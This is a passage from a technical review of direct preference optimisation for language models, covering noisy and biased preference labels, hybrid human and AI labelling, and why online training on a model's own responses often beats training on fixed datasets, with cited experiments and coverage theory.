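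Biased labels can mislead DPO more than random errors do. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) simulated preferences as a direction in a feature space and measured error as the angle between the true direction and the one DPO's loss recovered. The error was about 0.15 with clean labels, 0.38 when labels were flipped at random, and 0.59 when the flips depended on a feature unrelated to the true preference. A judge that favours bullet points is closer to the last case, and collecting more of its labels would not remove the bias.

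### Experiments with deliberately wrong labels

Gao and colleagues ran an experiment in which they knew the noise rate exactly. They used an 11-billion-parameter reward model to determine the correct label for each pair. A much smaller model, T5-Large, wrote eight responses to each prompt, and the researchers paired these responses at random. They corrupted some of the labels, trained T5-Large with DPO, and used the same reward model to compare the trained model with the model before DPO.

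With noise below 30%, each additional 10 percentage points of wrong labels lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped at 45% noise and did harm at 50%, when the labels were random. Results were similar whether errors were spread evenly or fell mostly on close pairs. None of the noise types depended on an irrelevant feature such as length, so the experiment does not show that systematic bias is equally harmless.

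Later experiments with newer models found the same decline, though its size varied. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* trained Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 1.7B and used GPT-5 to judge the results. Luo and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs and compared it with the same model trained on unflipped labels. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) found much less damage on a planning task.

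| Experiment | Compared with | 0% flipped | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues, UltraFeedback | DPO on unflipped labels | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 | – |
| *Unbiased Alignment*, Llama, Anthropic dialogues | SFT model | 85.4 | – | 80.4 | – | 69.8 |
| *Unbiased Alignment*, Qwen, Reddit summaries | SFT model | 73.9 | – | 65.4 | – | 54.5 |
| *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization*, planning | PaLM 2-L | – | 83.0 | 81.5 | 79.6 | – |

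The win rates (in %) are measured against different opponents, so only changes within a row are comparable. The percentages of flipped labels don't include errors that were already in the data. If a quarter of the original labels were wrong, flipping 20% of all labels at random would bring the true error rate to 35%, and flipping 40% would bring it to 45%.

Several variants of DPO are designed to limit the damage from wrong labels. *Unbiased Alignment* changes the loss so that a pair has almost no effect if its label strongly contradicts the policy. With 40% of labels flipped, this raised Llama's win rate on dialogues from 69.8% to 85.6%. Luo and colleagues give each pair a reliability weight. With 30% of its training labels flipped, their policy beat one trained with ordinary DPO on clean labels 55.1% of the time.

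Such methods may not work by finding the wrong labels. PLC-DPO, a rival method in the same experiment, did about equally well, although its corrections fell on flipped pairs no more often than they would by chance. Both methods also beat ordinary DPO when nobody had flipped any labels. They may be correcting errors already in UltraFeedback, or just stopping the policy from fitting every pair too closely.

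Having only one label per pair also limits how well any method can detect flipped labels. If the true reward difference is 1.39 and half the labels are flipped, Luo and colleagues' formula gives a 20% chance of misjudging whether a label was flipped, even when the true rewards are known.

### Why the policy's own responses are harder to label

Two samples from the same model are often close in quality. If their true reward difference is 0.2, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that an annotator will pick the better one only 55% of the time, so 45% of labels will be wrong even if annotators are careful. Developers can collect more labels per pair or, like Liu and colleagues, drop pairs whose scores differ by less than a set minimum. Gao and colleagues found that filtering by confidence could help, but a higher $\beta$ generally did not.

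Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, report that conventional reward models generalise poorly to text unlike their training data, while strong judges with reasoning abilities cope better but cost far more to run. They therefore send the judge only the cases where the reward model is uncertain. They developed this method for online reinforcement learning, but the same trade-off applies to online DPO.

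Choosing a reward model by its benchmark score doesn't necessarily solve this. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top models, a higher score on the original RewardBench correlated with worse results after RLHF. Malik and colleagues found a possible reason when they used 17 reward models to train the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B with PPO. Reward models built from the same line of models as the policy worked well across a wide range of benchmark scores. Those built from Llama 3.1 Instruct often failed to improve the policy, even with top scores. Both lines start from the same Llama 3.1 base model, so sharing a base model with the policy may not be enough. A reward model trained on a different set of prompts from those used in PPO also gave much worse results.

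The implications for DPO probably depend on when the pairs are made. In a separate test, Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models pick the best of 16 responses from the same Tülu model, without training it. The reward models' benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the responses they chose. Building one round of on-policy pairs is similar, since the reward model also scores samples from a fixed model. A high-scoring reward model from another lineage may therefore be good enough for offline DPO, while online DPO, in which the policy keeps changing, looks more like the PPO case. This is an inference, because Malik and colleagues did not run DPO with the different reward models.

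### Combining human and AI labels

Developers can let a model label most pairs and send the rest to people. Miranda and colleagues, in *Hybrid Preferences* (2024), trained a model to predict how well a reward model would perform with different mixes of human and AI labels. They used its predictions to decide which pairs people should label. These mixes produced better reward models than human or AI labels alone.

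*RLTHF* (2025) also directs human effort to the pairs that are hardest to label. In the public datasets it used, however, mistaken human labels were mixed in with those hard pairs, so a system that asks people about such pairs may collect many human errors. The developers therefore flipped the human labels that their model disagreed with, 25% of them in Anthropic's dialogue data and 20% in a set of Reddit summaries. DPO on the altered labels beat the SFT model by more than DPO on the original labels did, so the flips probably corrected more labels than they spoiled.

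Few experiments change the labeller, keep the responses the same, and compare the resulting DPO-trained models. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this comparison. Training a small OLMo 2 model on judge-ranked responses from many models raised its average over four benchmarks by 4.80 points. Training it on pairs from just two models, with the larger model's response always labelled as better, lowered the average by 0.14 points. But the responses changed along with the labelling rule, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from the judge.

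## Does a model learn more from its own responses than from a fixed dataset?

In most direct comparisons, a model learns more from its own responses, provided that new ones are generated as the model changes. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) ran the most careful early test in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. They compared the two kinds of training using the same starting model, loss and original labels.

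### One loss, two sources of responses

The experiments used T5, an older family of Google models, with policies of 770 million parameters. An 11-billion-parameter "golden" preference model, trained on human comparisons, replaced human judges, and its labels were treated as correct. It relabelled four public datasets: OpenAI's summarisation data, Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues, Anthropic's harmlessness dialogues, and side-by-side comparisons from Chatbot Arena.

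Tang and colleagues trained the offline policies directly on the relabelled pairs. For the online runs, they first trained a 770-million-parameter proxy preference model on the same pairs. The current policy then wrote two responses to each prompt, and the proxy chose between them. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an online learner gets new information about the true reward with every attempt. Here the only feedback came from a proxy trained on the fixed dataset, so it wasn't obvious that online training would help at all.

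Both kinds of training used IPO (identity preference optimisation), a close relative of DPO. Its loss for one pair is

$$\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2.$$

DPO always rewards a wider gap between the two log-ratios, whereas IPO sets a target gap of $1/(2\beta)$ and penalises gaps on either side of it. At $\beta=0.1$ the target is 5, so the earlier example pair, whose log-ratios of +2 and −3 are already 5 apart, would have no further effect on the policy.

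A policy that trains harder also moves further from its starting point, so comparing final checkpoints could mislead. Tang and colleagues instead measured many checkpoints and compared those with equal KL divergence from the SFT model. They scored each checkpoint by its win rate on 2,048 prompts. The golden model was the judge, and the opponent was a policy that had trained online against the golden model.

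In both online and offline training, the win rate first rose with KL divergence and then fell, as the policy began to fit errors in the proxy or quirks of the dataset. At equal KL, the online policies generally won more often, and their best checkpoints were better on all four datasets. The lead was larger for summaries and helpfulness than for the other two. Tuning can't explain the lead, since the offline runs covered several learning rates, values of $\beta$ and training lengths, while the online runs used one configuration.

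A large initial mismatch doesn't explain it either. The SFT stage had trained every policy to imitate both responses in each pair, so the fixed dataset started close to what the policy would write. Most of the gap must have opened during training.

### Testing the explanations

An online run trains the policy on far more varied responses than a fixed dataset contains. To test whether this variety explained the online run's better results, Tang and colleagues saved every pair from an online run and trained a new policy on them offline. Replaying the pairs in their original order reproduced the online run almost exactly, as expected, because the starting policy, data and updates were the same. Training on the pairs in random order did little better than training on the ordinary fixed dataset. Variety alone was therefore not enough, and the order of the responses mattered.

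Performance held steady when the data was slightly shuffled and dropped only when the shuffling was substantial. Chatbot Arena was an exception to the main result. Fully shuffled data came close to the online score there, so variety may account for most of that gap. In practice, using shuffled data doesn't avoid the need for online training, because an online run has to generate the data first.

Shuffling moves some of the weak responses from early in the run to late in training, so the offline policies may have needed better text. To test this, Tang and colleagues had the final online policy write both responses to each prompt, had the golden model label them, and trained the SFT model on the result for 20,000 steps. The trained policy was only slightly better than the SFT model, which suggests that strong responses are not sufficient. The test does not separate two possible explanations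 for the small gain. Two samples from one strong policy may differ little in quality, and the SFT model would seldom write either of them.

Two more datasets help to separate these. One paired responses from the SFT model with responses from an online policy after 800 steps, and the other paired the 800-step policy with the 4,000-step one. The paired responses differed in quality in both datasets, but the first gave better results, which suggests that distance from the starting model is the larger problem. Neither dataset clearly beat the original pairs.

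A third possible explanation was that offline policies rank responses poorly. Any policy trained this way can act as a classifier, because its implicit reward indicates which of two responses is better. The offline policies ranked 60–70% of the fixed pairs correctly, while the online policies ranked less than 50% correctly but wrote better responses. Among offline checkpoints, ranking accuracy had little relation to the win rate. Making a policy rank a fixed set of pairs more accurately is therefore unlikely to improve its responses much. The online runs may still have had an advantage from the proxy, which only they used. It ranked pairs of online samples more accurately than any policy did, although its accuracy fell as the policy drifted.

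To test whether the gap between online and offline training depended on comparing two responses, Tang and colleagues tried a loss called Best-of-2, which trains the model to imitate the better response and ignores the other. Online training still did better except on Chatbot Arena, where offline training did as well or slightly better. With this loss, however, training on shuffled online data worked about as well as the online run. The order of the data may matter mainly when the loss also lowers the probability of some responses.

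Policies with 3 and 11 billion parameters narrowed the gap slowly but did not close it. The gap between online training and the shuffled replay shrank faster on two of the three tasks tested. If that trend continued, variety would matter more for large models and exact timing would matter less. An 11-billion-parameter T5 model is too small to settle this for current models.

### An earlier result with human raters

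Guo and colleagues had compared online and offline DPO a few months before, with policies built on PaLM 2-XS, the smallest of three PaLM 2 sizes they used. In their method, online AI feedback, another language model labels the new pairs. Human raters strongly favoured the result:

| Task | Online DPO better | Tie | Offline DPO better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 63.7% | 28.6% | 7.7% |
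| Helpfulness | 58.6% | 21.2% | 20.2% |
| Harmlessness | 60.3% | 35.9% | 3.8% |

On the summarisation task, offline DPO's win rate against the SFT model dropped sharply after about 3,500 training steps, while online DPO's kept rising. The online policy also wrote longer summaries, but they still scored higher when Guo and colleagues compared summaries of similar length.

These margins can't be attributed to fresh responses alone, because the labeller changed too. The offline policy learned from human labels and the online one from labels by PaLM 2-L, the largest of the three sizes. When Guo and colleagues used smaller annotators, with Gemini Pro as judge, online DPO's win rate over offline DPO on summaries fell from 82% to 47% with PaLM 2-S and 36% with PaLM 2-XS, so with either smaller annotator it lost to offline DPO trained on human labels. On helpfulness, however, a PaLM 2-S policy learning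 from the smaller PaLM 2-XS still beat its offline counterpart 59% of the time.

### How fresh do the responses need to be?

Tang and colleagues' mild shuffling suggests that responses can be a little stale. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this directly on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. They generated responses with a separate copy of the model, which they updated to match the trained model every $s$ steps. Training is online when $s=1$, offline when the copy is never updated, and what they call semi-online in between.

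The comparison also included GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a reinforcement-learning method. GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt, then makes those that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

For mathematics, a program checked each final answer, and each pair consisted of a random correct response as the chosen one and a random incorrect response as the rejected one. Prompts whose responses were all correct or all incorrect were skipped. For open-ended requests taken from real ChatGPT conversations, a reward model called Athene-RM-8B scored the responses, and the highest-scoring was paired as chosen with the lowest-scoring as rejected.

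| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo judge | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4o judge | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.4 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 53.2 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s=100$ | 58.9 | 39.3 | – | – | – |
| Semi-online DPO, $s=10$ | 57.2 | 39.4 | 81.6 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s=5$ | – | – | 78.7 | 58.5 | 49.8 |
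| Online DPO, $s=1$ | 58.7 | 39.6 | 83.1 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 75.2 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

The first two columns give accuracy after training on mathematics. The others give scores after training on open-ended requests, with AlpacaEval 2 win rates controlled for length.

On mathematics problems, updating the generator every 100 steps worked as well as updating it at every step. On open-ended requests, intervals of 5 and 10 steps came close to online training on most measures, though the 10-step interval fell behind on Arena-Hard when GPT-4o was the judge. Training on these requests was unstable with an interval of 100. The training set for them had only 1,000 prompts, so the model went through all of them about every 32 steps. Semi-online training lets the generators prepare all the responses for an interval in parallel instead of waiting for each update.

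The offline pairs came from the starting model, so the experiment measures the benefit of generating new responses as the model trains. It does not compare the model's own responses with those from other models. Offline DPO achieved a little over half of online DPO's improvement on Math500. On AlpacaEval 2, it achieved between a quarter and a half, depending on the judge.

The mathematics result is harder to interpret because the online and semi-online runs also replaced the reference model with the latest checkpoint at each update, while the offline run kept the original, which kept its policy closer to the starting model. Without these replacements, online training on mathematics could collapse into very short answers. The open-ended runs all kept the original reference model, so they give a cleaner comparison, and the gap in them was at least as large. However, Athene-RM-8B favoured long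 answers, and responses grew longer over the online and semi-online open-ended runs. Lanchantin and colleagues chose checkpoints by a length-normalised reward to limit this effect.

Online DPO on open-ended requests alone raised the win rate but lowered the Math500 score from 47.4 to 35.0. Training on both kinds of prompt together avoided this drop, reaching 57.3 on Math500 and 65.6 on AlpacaEval 2 with GPT-4o as judge.

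### Larger models and smaller gaps

In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) report how they compared fixed and online pairs while building two open Swiss models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. For the fixed pairs, which were fully off-policy, 24 outside models answered every prompt, and the highest- and lowest-scoring responses formed the pair. The online runs selected pairs in the same way from responses sampled from the current policy.

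For the 8B model, the difference between online and offline DPO was small. A checkpoint that averaged 51.4 on the development benchmarks rose to 54.0 with offline DPO and 54.6 with online DPO. On a separate set of held-out benchmarks, it rose from 49.3 to 50.8 with offline DPO and 52.0 with online DPO. Most of these benchmarks, which cover subjects such as general knowledge, coding and safety, are less sensitive to style than AlpacaEval 2, so it's unsurprising that the gap is smaller than in Lanchantin and colleagues' win rates.

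In an earlier set of 8B runs, a bug caused the runs meant to be online to draw all their responses from the initial policy instead of the current one. The best of them still gained 4.4 points, compared with 3.7 for offline DPO on the outside models' responses. Refreshing can't explain that lead, because the responses were never refreshed. Training on the model's own responses might explain it, but the two runs also used different judges and different versions of the loss.

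At 70B the order reversed. Starting from a checkpoint that averaged 54.0, offline DPO reached 56.1 and online DPO 55.5. The averages conceal very different models:

| 70B model | Chat | Instruction following | Knowledge | Degenerate outputs | Mean length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 19.5 | 88.5 | 59.4 | 10.6% | 253 |
| Offline DPO | 39.5 | 84.1 | 56.4 | 10.6% | 501 |
| Online DPO | 24.2 | 88.5 | 61.7 | 2.2% | 231 |

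Offline DPO doubled the length of the answers and, with it, the chat score, but reduced performance on instruction following and knowledge. The online run was also badly tuned. It used the 8B model's learning rate and $\beta$, and in a separate test on the previous 70B model those settings had cut answers from 280 tokens to 160 and coding scores from 60.5 to 44.3. Gentler settings avoided these drops. The result suggests that copying settings from a small model to a large one can do harm, and it is weak evidence that large models do better with fixed data.

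Fixed data worked better than the model's own responses in two other experiments. *CroCo* (2026) found this for a 9-billion-parameter model on Danish tasks, and *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) found it with a weak annotator.

### What the comparisons do not hold equal

Only some of these experiments kept the labeller the same when they changed the responses.

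| Experiment | Source of the fixed responses | Labels for offline training | Labels for online training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | Public datasets that the SFT model had imitated | Golden preference model | Proxy trained on the golden labels |
| Guo and colleagues | Public datasets | People | PaLM 2-L |
| Lanchantin and colleagues | The starting model | Answer checker or Athene-RM-8B | The same |
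| Xu, Turki and colleagues | 24 outside models | Qwen3-235B, averaging four criteria | Qwen3.6-27B, on helpfulness alone |

Access to a separate preference model may be an advantage. Zhang (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, reports controlled experiments in which the explicit preference model was a key factor in iterative DPO's lead over offline DPO. That fits the high ranking accuracy of Tang and colleagues' proxy. If so, offline training could recover part of the lead, and Zhang proposes first training a preference model and then using its predicted probabilities in place of the dataset's one-sided labels. Access to a preference model can't explain all of the lead, because Lanchantin and colleagues used the same reward model or answer checker in every run and still found a large gap.

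The number of labels also differs. Guo and colleagues' online method labelled 128 new pairs at every step, or 256,000 in the first 2,000 steps, while the offline policy reused existing human labels. The best test with equal numbers of labels comes from outside language modelling. *How to Spend Your Oracle Budget* (2026) used DPO to train a model that predicts protein structures, with the same number of quality scores for online and offline training. With 100 scores, there was almost no difference. With 1,000, online DPO reached an average structural similarity of 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1, while offline DPO stayed between 0.55 and 0.57 regardless of the number of scores. The comparison covers only one protein, but it shows that online training can do better than offline training with the same number of labels, provided there are enough for it to keep adapting.

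Tang and colleagues compared methods at equal KL divergence but chose not to match their computation, which can differ greatly. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026), online reinforcement learning with a variant of GRPO used 46 times as much computation as the best offline methods on a 0.5-billion-parameter model and did slightly worse on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A 1.5-billion-parameter model produced enough correct solutions to learn from, and online reinforcement learning then scored 58.0%, against 54.4% for SFT and 49.8% for ordinary DPO.

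Offline data doesn't always require less compute, though. For the Apertus models, the fixed dataset required about 6.2 million scored responses, some of them from a model with 675 billion parameters. The 8B model's online run needed about 2.9 million, all from the 8B model, and finished in under 12 hours on 24 nodes, eight of which ran the judge. The 70B model's final online run used 144 nodes for a similar time.

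## Why should it matter which model wrote the responses?

Nothing in DPO's derivation explains why online training usually does better. One possible reason lies in the responses that appear in no pair.

### What the pairs leave open

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, a good answer (A), a poor one (B) and nonsense (C). The reference model writes A and B with probability 0.45 each and C with probability 0.10. The dataset compares only A and B, and annotators prefer A 80% of the time. With $\beta=1$, which keeps the numbers small, the DPO loss is lowest when A's log-ratio exceeds B's by $\ln 4\approx1.39$. Since the reference model writes A and B equally often, the policy reaches this minimum by making A four times as likely as B, whatever probability it gives C.

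| | A | B | C | DPO loss | KL divergence from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Good policy | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| Bad policy | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 1.78 |

Both policies reach the lowest possible loss, although one of them writes nonsense nine times in ten. More comparisons of A with B would not correct that policy.

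Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, gave an early version of this example, in which the reference model never writes C. They proved that every policy PPO can find with a reward model fitted to the same pairs also minimises the DPO loss, but that PPO cannot find some of the policies that minimise it. PPO samples from the policy and applies the KL penalty to those samples, so a policy that often writes C is penalised. The reward model was not trained on C either and may score it wrongly, but it would have to score C about 3.9 points higher than A to make the bad policy above optimal.

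Online DPO instead corrects the problem by sampling pairs from the bad policy. About 14% of those pairs would compare C with A, and the annotator could then mark down the nonsense response.

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, turned this into a theorem about coverage. They measure coverage by the largest value of

$$\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

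over all prompts and responses. Global coverage means that this ratio stays below some constant $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$ for every possible policy, which requires the reference model to give every possible response a probability of at least $1/C_{\mathrm{glo}}$. Local coverage requires a bound, $C_{\mathrm{loc}}$, only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model.

The theorem assumes that the reference model wrote the pairs, that true rewards are bounded, and that the learned rewards have a mean squared error of $\varepsilon$ on the reference model's responses. Under these assumptions, DPO falls short of the best achievable objective by at most order $C_{\mathrm{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. For reinforcement learning with a bounded reward model, the bound is of order $C_{\mathrm{loc}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, which is never larger and can be much smaller. Without global coverage,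 DPO has no guarantee, because some policy fits the rewards just as accurately but has an infinite KL divergence from the reference model.

A language model gives every text some nonzero probability, so global coverage technically holds. But a response of 200 tokens, each with probability 0.1, has a probability of $10^{-200}$, so the constant in the bound can reach $10^{200}$, which makes the bound useless. The constant for local coverage can also be large.

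The theorem also compares only the worst cases, and DPO need not end up with the bad policy. What a network learns about one response carries over to similar ones. Song and colleagues simulated 100 responses described by 16 shared features and drew pairs from only 50 of the responses. DPO raised the probability of the best response, which was not in any pair, even as the chosen responses became less likely. When they removed the shared features, DPO raised the average probability of unseen responses regardless of their quality.

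To test the theory on language models, Song and colleagues built HyPO, which adds one term to ordinary DPO. The term penalises KL divergence from the reference model on new responses that the policy writes during training. Nobody labels these responses, so any benefit must come from keeping the policy near the reference model. On Reddit summaries, HyPO raised the win rate of a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model from 44.4% to 50.5% and cut its KL divergence from 69 to 49. On AlpacaEval 2, Llama 3 8B Instruct reached a length-controlled win rate of 30.7% with HyPO and 28.4% with DPO, though both runs trained only the last four layers. HyPO still did worse than PPO on the summaries, and Song and colleagues accept that coverage may not explain everything about online training.

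### Coverage can improve during training

Song and colleagues treat coverage as fixed by the reference model. In online training, the model that writes the responses changes. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) analyses how this affects coverage.

In their setting, each response has a list of numerical features $\phi(x,y)$, and every policy has the form

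$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\theta^\top\phi(x,y)}.$$

Finding the best policy means finding its weights $\theta^*$. A comparison gives information about a feature only if the two responses differ in that feature. If a policy cites sources in nearly every answer, pairs of its answers give little evidence about how much annotators value citations.

Coverage here compares how much the features vary in the best policy's responses with how much they vary in the sampling policy's. Let $C(r)$ be the worst coverage, meaning the largest ratio, among policies whose weights are within distance $r$ of $\theta^*$. In each round, the current policy writes $n$ new pairs, annotators label them, and DPO fits a new policy to that batch, keeping the original reference model. If the weights were within $r_k$ of the target before the round, then with high probability they are within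 $r_{k+1}$ afterwards, where

$$r_{k+1}^2\approx\frac{\text{constant}}{n}\,C(r_k),$$

up to logarithmic factors. With a large enough batch, the policy moves closer to the target. Its responses then have better coverage, so the next batch is more informative and the error shrinks again.

Let $R$ be the largest possible starting distance. Once $n$ exceeds a threshold proportional to $C(R)$, the squared error after $K$ rounds is at most of order

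$$\max\left(\frac{R^2}{n},\;R^2\rho^{2K}\right),$$

where $\rho$ is some number below 1. The second term shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. To bring the error down to $\varepsilon$, online DPO needs about $\max\big(R^2/\varepsilon^2,\;C(R)\ln(R/\varepsilon)\big)$ comparisons in total. Any offline method that uses only the starting model's responses needs at least about $C(R)/\varepsilon^2$ in the worst case.

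For example, suppose $R=10$, $C(R)=e^{10}\approx22{,}000$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$. If we ignore constants and some logarithmic factors, the offline method needs 2.2 million comparisons and online DPO needs about 100,000. But both methods need roughly $C(R)$ comparisons before they learn much, because the starting model writes the first batch in either case.

The result depends on several assumptions:

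- Preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, and every round's labels come from the true preferences.
- Some policy of the assumed form is the best one, and its own responses vary in every feature.
- Coverage worsens in a regular way with distance from the target (technically, $\sqrt{C(r)}$ is convex, or nearly so).

The assumption about labels matters most in practice, since a reward model fitted once to old data adds no new information about preferences.

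The theory gives no reason to prefer a policy's own responses just because the policy wrote them. Kim and colleagues also analyse batches in which half the pairs come from a fixed distribution, designed before training so that the responses vary in every useful feature. With these batches, two rounds are enough, and the number of comparisons needed no longer depends on the starting model's coverage.

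In their experiments, a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model learned to summarise Reddit posts over five rounds, with a larger reward model labelling the pairs. The offline run made five passes over the first round's pairs. It stopped improving early and then got worse, while the online run continued to gain. Llama 3 8B Instruct, trained on UltraFeedback prompts, gave these length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

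| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Before DPO | 32.0% |
| Offline DPO, three passes | 41.3% |
| Online DPO, first round | 39.8% |
| Online DPO, second round | 43.2% |
| Online DPO, third round | 45.4% |

Online DPO overtook offline DPO only in the second round, as expected if the benefit comes from changing the sampling policy. The two methods scored similarly on knowledge and reasoning benchmarks, with offline DPO slightly ahead on some. The researchers did not measure coverage in either language-model experiment, so the steady gains are consistent with their theory but do not rule out other explanations.

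### How quickly probability moves

Coverage theories describe what a model could learn from a dataset if it fit the data perfectly. Tajwar and colleagues study how quickly training approaches that fit, which matters because developers usually stop long before the loss reaches its minimum.

There are two ways to move a policy $p$ towards a target $q$. Imitating good responses from a fixed dataset reduces the forward KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$, which is large if the policy gives very low probability to any response that is likely under the target. Reinforcement learning on the policy's own samples reduces the reverse divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$, which is large if the policy produces responses that are very unlikely under the target. The forward objective is mode-covering, meaning that it spreads probability over all the good responses, while the reverse objective is mode-seeking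 and can concentrate on a few of them.

When each response has its own adjustable score, one training step with learning rate $\alpha$ changes the log-probability of response $y$ by

$$\text{forward: }\alpha\big(q(y)-p(y)\big)+\text{constant},$$

$$\text{reverse: }\alpha\,p(y)\left[\log\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}+\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\right]+\text{constant}.$$

Suppose the policy writes each of two responses with probability 0.2, and their target probabilities are 0.40 and 0.01. A forward step widens the gap between their log-probabilities by $0.39\alpha$. A reverse step widens it by $0.2\alpha\ln40\approx0.74\alpha$, nearly twice as much.

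If the policy wrote each of them only 1% of the time, the forward step would still widen the gap by $0.39\alpha$, but the reverse step would widen it by only $0.037\alpha$. A policy learns slowly from its own samples about responses it rarely writes. It has to reach them gradually, by making somewhat better responses more common and then sampling from the improved policy.

DPO can also move probability quickly because it pushes down the rejected response, an effect that Tajwar and colleagues call a negative gradient. They prove that, for suitable pairs, this widens the gap between chosen and rejected responses faster than imitation alone. Much of the freed probability goes to responses that are already likely, which again is mode-seeking. Offline DPO has the negative gradient too, so in their theory it is a separate benefit from on-policy sampling, and the two can be combined.

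The first experiments used an artificial task with 10-token responses and a known reward. The best responses were unlikely under the reference model in one version of the task and already common in the other. With the total data fixed, sampling smaller batches more often from the latest policy worked better in both versions, but stale data did much less harm when good responses were already common. An online version of IPO, the relative of DPO that Tang and colleagues used, beat both offline IPO and an online method without a negative gradient.

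The next experiments rewarded language models for the length of their responses, using a reward model trained on preference pairs:

| Task | Preferred response | Result of using fresher samples |
|---|---|---|
| Min Length | The shorter one, though the reference model seldom writes very short responses | Faster learning and shorter responses |
| Mode Length | The one closer to the average length in the data | Little difference |
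| Skew Length | The shorter one, with 95% of the data cut to mostly short lengths | Faster learning, with a larger advantage than in Min Length |

These results support the paper's claim that on-policy sampling helps most when the best responses are unlikely under the reference model. Online DPO also learned fastest and did best on Min Length and Skew Length, while all methods did about equally well on Mode Length.

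Tajwar and colleagues then tested a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model on AlpacaFarm, a benchmark of ordinary instructions with simulated human preferences. Fresher samples gave higher rewards with two online methods, REINFORCE and a form of weighted imitation. In separate offline tests on AlpacaFarm and UltraFeedback, DPO improved the model much more than imitating the chosen responses did. They tested on-policy sampling together with DPO only on the artificial tasks, so the evidence that the two benefits add up is weaker for realistic instructions.

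Some reuse of samples did little harm. On Min Length, PPO did about as well with eight updates per batch of samples as with one. Imitating the best of several samples worked better with two updates than with one, but heavier reuse hurt. The difference may arise because PPO limits the influence of samples that the current policy would no longer write.

### When judging is easier than writing

The reward model used in online training has often been trained only on the fixed dataset, as in Tang and colleagues' experiments, so it is puzzling that new samples help at all. With unlimited computation, a developer could work out the best policy for that reward model without sampling from the current policy. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under idealised conditions, online and offline training have the same solution when the reward model and the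 policy can represent the same set of rewards. This holds for any amount of data and any coverage.

In practice, the researchers still found a gap between online and offline DPO. They trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, using the same starting checkpoint and the same preference data for the policy and the reward model. For online DPO, the policy generated 25 summaries per post, and the highest- and lowest-scoring summaries formed a pair. Online DPO beat offline DPO by 10 to 12 percentage points when GPT-4o judged the summaries, and the gap stayed about the same when the researchers varied the amount of preference data. One round of online DPO also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO, with no new human labels.

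Swamy and colleagues then tested other explanations. Both methods used DPO with the same settings, which is evidence against explanations based on regularisation or the training algorithm. Nearly tripling the number of online prompts barely helped, so extra computation on redundant samples was probably not the cause. They did find that the separate reward model ranked held-out pairs more accurately than DPO's implicit reward and picked better summaries from a set of samples.

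Their explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. A reward model can learn a simple rule from limited data, and online training then searches only for policies that score well under that rule. Offline DPO has to learn the more complicated writing behaviour directly. In support, they found that a reward model much smaller than the policy chose summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy.

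If this explanation is right, the advantage should disappear when judging is no easier than writing. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways. When they limited summaries to two words, which makes writing simpler, online DPO improved on offline DPO by only about one percentage point. In the second test, they scored summaries with ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with one human summary. A perfect judge would need to know that summary, and could then copy it. Online DPO gave no improvement here, but a further pass of offline DPO helped slightly, so the policy had not reached its limit.

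Neither test is decisive. Limiting summaries to two words also leaves far fewer possible responses, so a fixed dataset covers them better. A reward model that has no access to the human summary may give poor labels, which would spoil online training under almost any theory.

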